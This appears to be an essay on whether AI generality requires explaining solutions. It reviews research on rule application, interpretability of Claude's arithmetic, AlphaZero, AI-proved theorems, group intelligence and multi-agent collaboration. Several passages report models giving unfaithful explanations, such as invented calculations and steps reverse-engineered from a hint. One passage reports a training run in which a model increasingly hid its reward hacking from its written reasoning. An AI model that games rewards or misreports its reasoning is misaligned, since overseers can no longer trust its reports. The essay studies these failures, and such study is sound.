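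| Model | Classifying (1 = guessing) | Generating | Editing | Incoherence (1 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

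The last column comes from a separate test. The researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting ideas of the concepts, not just mistaken ones. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 better than the other models. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but got more than half of the edits wrong, so most of its failures must have some other cause.

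A third test covered more subjects. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked this answer wrong.

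One weakness of the study is that it assumes people who can state a concept correctly can also use it. Ryle's chess pupil, who can recite every maxim and still plays stupidly, shows that this might not be true. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before crediting her with understanding it. They therefore ran a separate analysis of concepts that a model had defined correctly and had also applied correctly in classifying several examples. Success on further examples rose only modestly. They also argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. This is plausible for the rhymes, but they base it on looking at examples, and scores from people who had taken the same test would have been more convincing.

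A definition also isn't an explanation of a solution, but it can serve much the same purpose. Someone who had never heard of ABAB could read GPT-4o's answer and then write a verse that rhymes, which the model couldn't do. This is a problem for the evidence reading of the solve-and-explain definition, on which explaining well is a sign of intelligence. It is much less of a problem for Turing's oral examination, because an examiner who heard the definition and then asked for a verse would have immediately found that the model couldn't write one.

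### Newer models

The failure rates are probably out of date, because they come from models of early 2025 and today's are far more capable. The closest recent studies didn't repeat the same test, but they suggest that some gap remains between stating a rule and using it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on an imaginary world where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The models had to infer the world's rules, rewrite them in a form they could use, and make predictions. In two of its five attempts, Claude stated the rules correctly but then dropped or distorted one when rewriting them. The other two models tended to fail at different stages, and Gemini usually got the rules wrong at the start. Five attempts per model are enough to show that a model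 can still state rules correctly and then fail to rewrite them accurately, but too few to show how common this is.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models were good at noticing when someone used a technical term in the wrong context, but didn't reliably judge definitions of the terms. They overlooked omissions in definitions, and sometimes rejected correct definitions because they made false connections between concepts. In the earlier study, definitions were the part the models got right, so a model can be able to produce correct definitions without reliably recognising them.

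### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can also solve a problem and give a good explanation that has little to do with the method it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, works out that 36 + 59 is 95.

The researchers couldn't identify the method by examining individual artificial neurons, because each one tends to have several unrelated functions. So they built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then graphed which features had influenced which others in producing the answer. To check such graphs, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model and saw whether its output changed as expected.

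They found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it is an excellent explanation because a child who followed it could add any two numbers. But the trace showed no sign that the model had done this. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, while training directly shaped how it adds, without anyone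 describing a method to it.

The model also uses this method for other kinds of questions. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model's explanation of addition leaves out that it can use the same arithmetic in many settings, including ones where nobody has mentioned a sum.

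Other models may add in stranger ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by moving around the helix, roughly like turning the hand of a clock. Schoolbooks don't teach addition this way, so a model that learned to explain by imitating people would have had no description of its own method to imitate.

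The people in Maier's two-cord experiment had much the same problem as Claude when they wrongly explained how they had thought of the pendulum. But people are usually right about how they add on paper. This may be because they learned the method from an explanation, so the two match. If so, people's explanations should be most faithful for skills they were taught in words and least faithful for skills they picked up through practice. Language models pick up nearly all of their skills through something more like practice, even when their training data also contains explanations.

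Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what the model does. They can't rule out that the model also used a route they missed. They also chose examples where the tracing worked, so the study shows that unfaithful explanations exist but not how common they are.

### Reasoning before the answer

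Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have helped it find the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next, so the reasoning can be part of the solution as well as a description of it. This makes written reasoning more likely to be faithful than an explanation produced afterwards.

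An AI system's explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful to how it solved the problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts an easy problem with a hard one. For a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps were faithful, and the researchers could find the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network. For a problem involving the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When a user supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the number in the hint. The hint shaped the solution, as the swinging cord did in Maier's experiment, but the written steps didn't mention it.

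Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its results. Terms related to reward hacking (getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

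In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the change. The model in the addition example never learned to describe its own method, whereas this model's descriptions were more accurate at first and training made them worse. A developer who rewards a model for explanations that sound good should expect something similar, because the model can earn the reward with a false explanation.

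### Learning chess from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human, but it can't explain its moves. It consists of a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure, which explores how the game might continue, and neither produces reasons for the moves.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract AlphaZero's knowledge in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In one example position, White has a strong attack against Black's king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps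 White's advantage.

The researchers assumed that the network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, meaning a list of numbers $v$ that says how much each artificial neuron contributes to the concept. To find such directions, they used the search procedure's own choices. In a given position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations, selects one and rejects the others. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the continuation that AlphaZero selected. So they looked for

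$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the selected continuation, $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one, and $T$ is the number of steps. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, makes most of them zero and so keeps the concept simple. (A $v$ consisting entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so a useful search has to exclude it.) For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality goes the other way.

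This produces many candidate concepts, most of which might be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. To check that a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on grandmasters' games, and kept concepts that the human games didn't seem to contain. To check that it was teachable, they showed positions that illustrated it to another AI agent that lacked the concept, and kept it if the agent then learned faster how to play such positions. This second filter directly tests whether knowledge can be transferred to another machine.

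Finally, the researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that all four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans.

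The evidence is promising but limited. The earlier version of the paper says that the results "show" an improvement, and the later version says that they "suggest" one, which seems more accurate. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned AlphaZero's concepts or got used to the kind of puzzle it generates. This is also a favourable case because the players were among the best in the world, and the researchers relied on their ability to see what the examples had in common.

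If the grandmasters did learn, AlphaZero had knowledge that people could use, but it didn't explain that knowledge to them. The researchers found the concepts, chose the examples and decided which concepts could be taught. They had trouble putting a concept into words, and described the one behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. The grandmasters then had to work out why the moves were good. This fits Deutsch's view that the recipient does the hard part of communication, but it also shows how little a source of knowledge has to contribute. AlphaZero only played chess, whereas a meerkat that brings its pups live scorpions at least responds to their calls.

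### What a checked proof leaves unexplained

Unlike AlphaZero, the AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 produce solutions that are arguments. A proof is meant to give reasons, so any system that can prove hard theorems might seem to satisfy the explaining half of the definition.

A proof can fully justify a result without doing much to explain it. For example, dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement, and a person could prove it from the colours of the squares. Software that checks proofs would accept both, but only the second shows why the task is impossible.

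Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, with a computer checking well over a thousand cases. The mathematician William Thurston later argued that the proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was, and that doubts about the proof had little to do with it.

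AI developers now often supply two versions of a proof. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, OpenAI's system produced a conventional written proof of its result on fluid flow and a version checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. The Lean version establishes that the theorem is true, but any explanation has to come from the written proof, and the Lean check doesn't show whether the written proof explains anything.

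The best evidence about how people come to understand such proofs concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), an article from the Chinese press, reports that OpenAI gave this result and two others to teams of outside experts, called shepherds, who were to understand and verify the proofs, write accounts that people could read, and identify the earlier work behind them. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the physicist David Gross as leading a collaboration "to interpret an AI result". OpenAI evidently expected people to do much of the explaining.

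On 3 November, the five committee members wrote that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones and whether the Lean proof agreed with the informal one. By 25 November they had finished with the first submission. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

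So the experts took about a month to establish exactly what the system had proved, and understanding why it is true is a further task. In the same statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that they planned to organise meetings, first for their own group and eventually for the wider community, "to facilitate understanding of these remarkable developments". They would hardly need these meetings if reading the written proof were enough to understand it.

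This doesn't show that the system is bad at explaining. New mathematics is difficult to read whoever wrote it, and an expert who has only the text can't ask questions as a student can. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians needed about three years to work out all the details, but nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence. A fairer test would let mathematicians question the system about each step they found obscure, as Turing's examiner did, and then see whether they could use what they learned to prove something new.

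The committee also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. This omission affects faithfulness as well as fairness, because a reader who doesn't know where an idea came from has an incomplete account of how someone reached the solution, even if every step of the proof is correct. But people at OpenAI prepared and submitted the material, so it is unclear how much of the omission came from the system.

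### Missing explanations and false ones

AlphaZero fails the explaining half of the definition most clearly, because it has no way to give explanations. People who watch it play can see that it hasn't explained why it retreated the queen, so anyone who wants to know has to investigate, as Schut and colleagues did.

Language models almost always give an explanation, so whether they fail depends on what the definition requires of one. If an explanation only has to help the recipient, Claude 3.5 Haiku passes on addition, because it describes carrying the one, which is what a pupil needs to learn. GPT-4o also passes on rhyme schemes, where its difficulty is in solving the problem rather than explaining it. The systems behind the 2026 proofs supply written arguments, though how much those arguments teach remains an open question.

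If an explanation has to be faithful, Claude 3.5 Haiku fails on addition because its explanation misdescribes what it did. This failure is more dangerous than AlphaZero's because a convincing false explanation gives the listener no reason to look further. But it isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence, unless we would also say that of the professor who attributed his pendulum solution to imagining monkeys.

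A model can also explain one solution faithfully and make up its explanation of the next. Anthropic's researchers found faithful steps for a square root and an invented calculation for a cosine, and the two would have looked equally plausible to a reader. One good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model's other explanations are faithful.

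## Does general intelligence belong to individuals or to groups?

AlphaZero and the researchers who studied it together came close to solving chess problems and explaining the solutions, though neither could do both alone. People often divide work this way, and some researchers conclude that human intelligence belongs to groups and that testing one person or machine therefore misses most of it. The solve-and-explain definition is compatible with this view because it doesn't specify whether the explainer is an individual or a group.

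### A scribe and a steam engine

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". In their account, each great increase in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, not from better brains. Language let people build on earlier generations' knowledge. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and conclude that the system was more intelligent than he was.

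The accounting system did something the scribe couldn't, but very little else, while the scribe could presumably also cook, bargain and learn a new game. If Deep Blue is narrow, so is the accounting system. A whole city would be a better example of a group with broad abilities. The accounting system also fits a performance definition much better than the solve-and-explain definition, because it could have worked even if nobody in it knew why it worked.

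Evans and colleagues add that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of habitats. The evidence is mixed, since Reader, Hager and Laland found no link between intelligence and group size.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make a more moderate case. They attribute humanity's achievements to "communities of knowledge", a term from cognitive scientists Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman. Even simple parts of our lives depend on a great deal of knowledge that other people have and we don't. Anyone who uses a zip without being able to explain how it works, for example, relies on such a community. Pothos and Widdows think written language made these communities global.

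Their history of the steam engine shows how solving and explaining can be spread over many people and decades. In the 1760s James Watt greatly improved the engine by condensing the steam in a separate chamber. Between the 1820s and the 1860s, Carnot, Kelvin and Clausius developed thermodynamics while trying to understand how heat in the boiler relates to the work done by the piston. With radio, the explanation came first. Maxwell's theory of the 1860s predicted invisible waves, and in the 1880s Hertz used it to transmit and receive them.

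This is a good argument that a community can solve and explain far more than any of its members, but it doesn't show that the members lack general intelligence. Watt could surely have told an apprentice why a separate chamber saved steam, even though he couldn't have written Clausius's equations. Written explanations also help solve problems only when somebody reads and understands them. Pothos and Widdows themselves think that the greatest human achievements also needed invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness, all of which individuals have.

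Evans and colleagues infer from the history they recount that more powerful AI will come from societies of people and AI agents rather than from "a single colossal oracle". But they also describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social life. Like the castaway who grew up among speakers, a single model might keep what it learned from that output.

### Getting home from a desert island

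*Socially-Minded Intelligence* places intelligence in the relation between a person and a group. Suppose a plane crash leaves you on a desert island with a few strangers, and you want above all to get home. A high IQ would help, and so would a cohesive group whose members think in different ways. The paper focuses on a third advantage, everyone's ability to switch between acting alone, in subgroups and as a whole group. The group could then send out separate parties to forage and explore. If the others decided to stay on the island forever, you could leave them and build your own raft.

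An individual's socially-minded intelligence is how flexibly she can perceive, think and act with others to pursue her own goals. A group's socially-minded intelligence is how well its members can switch roles to serve the group's goals. The two can conflict. A scientist who wants to be first author of well-known papers may do better in a fragmented laboratory where she can claim the credit than in a more effective one where members share it equally.

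On this account, people can become more intelligent without changing, by joining others who share their goals and accept them as part of the group. They can also lose all their socially-minded intelligence by being alone. The paper treats socially-minded intelligence as an addition to individual intelligence, not a replacement for it, which makes this less odd than it would be as a claim about intelligence in general. The paper also fairly objects that someone who normally solves problems with other people will probably do worse than usual on a test that forbids it.

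However, the paper builds on Legg and Hutter's definition, so explaining counts only when it helps someone reach a goal, and often it isn't needed. Ants tell one another about food with chemical trails, and engineers who design swarms of simple robots or programs sometimes want the agents to be "myopic, mute, senile and rather stupid", as one of them put it. Such groups can solve problems even though their members never explain anything to one another.

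### An IQ test for groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have a measurable intelligence of their own in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, using 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did the same kinds of task. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, as individuals do on IQ tests. A single factor, which the researchers called *c* by analogy with *g* in individuals, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second.

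The *c* factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 when the task was playing checkers on a computer and 0.28 when it was an architectural design problem. Its correlation with the average intelligence of a group's members was only about 0.15. Groups scored higher when members shared speaking turns more equally, and when members were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because women did better on the eyes test on average.

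The eyes test may not measure what its name suggests. The same team found in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* that the test predicted *c* equally well in groups that could communicate only by typing and couldn't see each other's eyes. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* adds that many people score close to the maximum, so the test does not distinguish well between them.

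The figure of 43% also sounds more impressive than it is. If there are $k$ tasks and every pair of them has the same correlation $r$, the main factor accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Five uncorrelated tasks would still give a main factor that accounted for 20% of the variation, and in a small sample chance would usually push this higher. Correlations of 0.27 raise it to 42%. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, report that same average correlation in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They pooled 22 of their own studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found that *c* accounted for 44% of the variation. How members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill and then by who was in the group. The formula shows that groups' results on different tasks are related only modestly. It doesn't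 show that *c* is an illusion, because the same caution about percentages applies to *g*.

### Who can reproduce it?

Other researchers doubt that *c* exists, or that it is anything more than the members' own ability. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples from earlier studies and concluded that the data don't support a general factor that explains much of how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new studies with groups in Britain and India. They found that groups' results on different tasks were correlated, but they traced around 80% of the differences between groups to the members' individual IQs.

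Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while independent researchers had always failed at least partly. The independent studies were few and mostly small, so they could easily have missed a real effect, but the pattern is a good reason not to rely on the original team's results alone. The analysis by Riedl and colleagues doesn't remove this doubt, because it left out other researchers' studies.

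Rowe and colleagues also compared how well *c* and the members' average IQ predicted performance on tasks outside the tests. The correlation was 0.26 for *c* and 0.06 for average IQ, but the IQ figure comes from just five samples. In three earlier meta-analyses of team performance, the correlation with average IQ was 0.28. If that figure is closer to the truth, testing people individually predicts their group's performance about as well as testing the group.

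There may also be more than one factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, one for acquired knowledge such as vocabulary and one for reasoning about new problems, fitted the results better than a single factor. With so few groups, this is only a hint. They also describe another team's review, which found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks involving planning, creativity or conflict. If that is right, *c* is weak evidence that groups have general intelligence, because it disappears on the open-ended problems that a general problem solver should be able to handle.

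Even an undisputed *c* factor wouldn't show that intelligence belongs to groups rather than to their members. As with the common factor in mice, it would show only that some groups do consistently better than others. The factor also has little to do with explaining. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes a test in which groups brainstorm, choose answers, negotiate and carry out coordinated work. Groups do best at the brainstorming when members work mostly on their own. One of the coordinated tasks is to retype a text in a shared document without typing over one another. Explaining should help with the puzzles with a demonstrably right answer, as it did when students argued about the Linda puzzle, but a group could do well on much of the test without it.

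### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues believe that groups also exist inside single AI models. As evidence, they cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. It proposes that models trained to reason before answering do better partly because they imitate a conversation between people with different views.

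The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. Another AI model then checked their output for signs of conversation. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to a different perspective. These figures account for its longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote in this conversational way more often on harder problems.

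Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversation helps by altering a feature inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The feature responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and they strengthened or suppressed it while the model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, the model can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

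This shows that the feature affects accuracy, but not that conversation does. Strengthening randomly chosen features typical of conversation raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening other random features, so most of the gain must come from something specific to surprise. A model that writes "Oh!" may go back and check its work, and the altered model did check its results against the target nearly six more times per problem. But in the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and three similar habits account for less than a quarter of the improvement. The rest might come from the debate or from something they didn't measure.

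Their training experiments are more persuasive. They rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers in the number game, with a small bonus for using the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more self-questioning and internal disagreement, although neither was rewarded. They also first trained some models on examples of reasoning written as a dialogue, and others on correct solutions to the same problems written as a monologue. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues got 38% right and the one trained on monologues got 28%. For a small Llama model after 150 steps, the figures were 40% and 18%. However, a Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up.

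So writing in the form of a dialogue seems to help small models learn this kind of puzzle. But text that reads like a conversation needn't come from several thinkers. A person working alone may write "Wait, did I carry the 1? No, I didn't", and a novelist can write an argument between five characters. Kim and colleagues checked that their AI judge could count the speakers in transcripts of real debates, and its counts correlated 0.86 with the true numbers. But debates have several speakers, so they can't test whether the judge would count just one when a single person thinks aloud and changes her mind.

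The researchers decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues are less cautious and write of a society debating "inside every reasoning model". The voices in a model's reasoning can all read everything written so far, unlike the members of a real group, who know different things and have to find out what the others know.

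### Two copies and half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested AI models in that situation. They gave two copies of a model separate maps of the same six-by-six maze. Each map hid about half the squares, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The copies could write whatever they liked to each other, but had to agree on every move. The researchers tested 32 models, with 100 attempts each, and compared each model's results with how it did alone.

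About half the models solved nearly all the mazes when they had a complete map. When each model had to combine two half-maps by itself, about a third did noticeably worse. When two copies of a model had one half-map each, nearly all the models did worse. In one failed conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order.

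A good opening message could prevent much of this. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if its partner did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. Two weaker models also did much better when o3 wrote only the opening message of their conversation. o3 had seen only half the maze by then, so it couldn't have given away the solution. Its message set out how to describe positions, where the start was and what o3 needed to know, all of which had to be established before anyone could follow an explanation of a solution.

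Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested whether the loss came from the difficulty of combining two partial views or from having to do it with a partner. They gave 11 models 32 kinds of task, with 50 attempts at each. The spatial tasks were mostly mazes and routes, the relational tasks involved things like family trees, and the constraint tasks included timetables and seating plans. These are the average scores, out of 1.

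| | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the information | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One model with both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies with one partial view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Lost by having to merge the views | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Lost by having to coordinate | 0.273 | 0.172 | 0.103 |

Coordination therefore accounts for 80% to 86% of the loss. The models combined the information well enough when they had all of it, but were bad at getting it from each other. They stated things that neither had seen, failed to ask questions, proposed answers before putting both views together, and accepted proposals without checking them. In one maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map, proposed a route through a square it had marked as a wall, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

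Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning depends on listeners who challenge such things. Sun and colleagues produced some of this behaviour by instructing each model to say where its claims came from, ask its partner a specific question, summarise both views before proposing an answer, and redo the work before accepting one. This recovered about 38% of the lost score, give or take 14 points, and the conversations took slightly fewer turns. The instructions didn't make the models any better at reasoning, so much of the problem lay in how they habitually worked together.

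These results don't contradict the experiments in which people did better in groups. Those people all had the whole puzzle and could gain from one another's ideas. The AI models each had half, and the researchers compared them with a solver that had all of it, which made it much harder for the pair to do better. Two people with half the puzzle each might also do worse than one person with all of it. Neither AI study tested people, so we don't know whether the models collaborated worse than people do.

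The figures also come from older models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the weakest models lost about half their score when they had to collaborate, while the strongest lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs on the constraint tasks. Today's models are considerably more capable, so they probably lose less, at least on puzzles this simple.

### Can a loner be general?

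Davidson and colleagues call collaboration "a distinct axis of capability". It does seem distinct, because a model can solve a maze alone and fail with a partner. But models that did better alone also tended to lose less performance when paired, so the two abilities usually go together, as reading and writing do in people.

If they are distinct, a solver that worked only by itself could still meet the solve-and-explain definition. It might solve a maze from a complete map and then explain the route to someone who had the same map. Explaining a finished solution is easier than working one out with a partner who knows things you don't. But in many problems, the information is divided among people. A doctor has to learn from the patient where it hurts, and a mediator has to learn what each side would accept. A solver that failed at all such problems would have a serious gap in its abilities,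 whichever definition we used.

### Can a team be general?

A performance definition applies to teams quite easily. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* treats a group as an agent to the extent that its members share goals and act together. The survivors on the island would count as an agent if they cooperated, but strangers in a queue wouldn't. We could then give the team many kinds of problems and score the results. A team of specialists might solve a very wide range of problems even if each member could solve only one kind.

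The solve-and-explain definition is harder to apply to groups, because it depends on who the "others" are. If the team has to explain, the others must be people or systems outside it. What the members tell one another is then part of how the team solves the problem, much like one person's thoughts. This weakens one of the best arguments for the group view. When students convinced their classmates of the right answer, individuals were explaining to other individuals. If we treat the group as the thinker, the same discussion shows only that the group can solve the puzzle.

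A team could appoint one member to explain what another had solved. This works well if the spokesperson understands the solver. If not, the spokesperson has to reconstruct the reasoning, as researchers did with AlphaZero, and the explanation may be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the problem was solved.

Sometimes a group has no consistent reasoning for anyone to report. Suppose three judges must decide whether a woman owes damages. She owes them only if she had a valid contract and broke it.

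| | Was the contract valid? | Did she break it? | Must she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from his or her own views. But the court decides by two votes to one that she needn't pay, while a majority thinks the contract was valid and a majority thinks she broke it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The court can report that two judges voted no for different reasons, but it can't explain its verdict by combining the majority views. AI agents that vote on an answer could end up in the same position.

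A team can therefore be general when none of its members are, and two capable models can fail together at a maze that either could solve alone. So we have to test a team and its members separately. This will matter more as AI agents copy themselves and hand out parts of a task, as Evans and colleagues describe. It may be unclear whether to count such a system as one agent or a hundred, but if a single copy can't explain the finished solution, we should ask the whole system to explain it.

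## How to measure AI generality if explanation counts

A test based on the solve-and-explain definition would work the same way for a single model and for a system of a hundred agents. An examiner gives the system new problems of many kinds, and it solves them and explains its solutions. People who mostly can't yet solve such problems study the explanations, then try related problems alone. Half of the result is the share of problems the system solved, which existing benchmarks measure. The other half is how much the explanations improved people's problem-solving.

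Suppose the system explains why dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. The related problems might include a ten-by-ten board with two squares of the same colour missing, where the answer is also no. They should also include a chessboard with one square of each colour missing, which dominoes can always cover, because a recipient who has only learned to say no will get it wrong.

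A test of generality should have the system solve and explain the same kinds of problem, because a model can explain a rule well and still fail to apply it ("Potemkin understanding").

### Better than studying alone

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed something close to the explaining half of this test in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they could by studying the data themselves.

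Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write Michie's comparison as

$$E_{ex}=\tau_{ex}-\tau_{h}$$

where $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score on new problems of people who studied a machine's explanations, and $\tau_{h}$ is the average score of a similar group who studied only examples. Without the second group, an examiner would credit the machine with everything people worked out for themselves.

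In their own trial, people learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test rules out about half of the remaining possibilities whatever its result, and the same strategy works for finding a clog in water pipes or a number in an ordered list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The AI explanations made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of problem, although AI judges had rated them above explanations made from hand-written templates.

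The experts' explanations helped with circuits among the 56 people who had started well, but the researchers found this only in an exploratory analysis. Machine explanations have also worked in other research. In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues found that people could apply a definition a program had learned, although they couldn't reliably work it out from examples. The language models in the newer trial are also out of date. But the trial is still a good reason not to use AI judges in place of the people an explanation is meant for.

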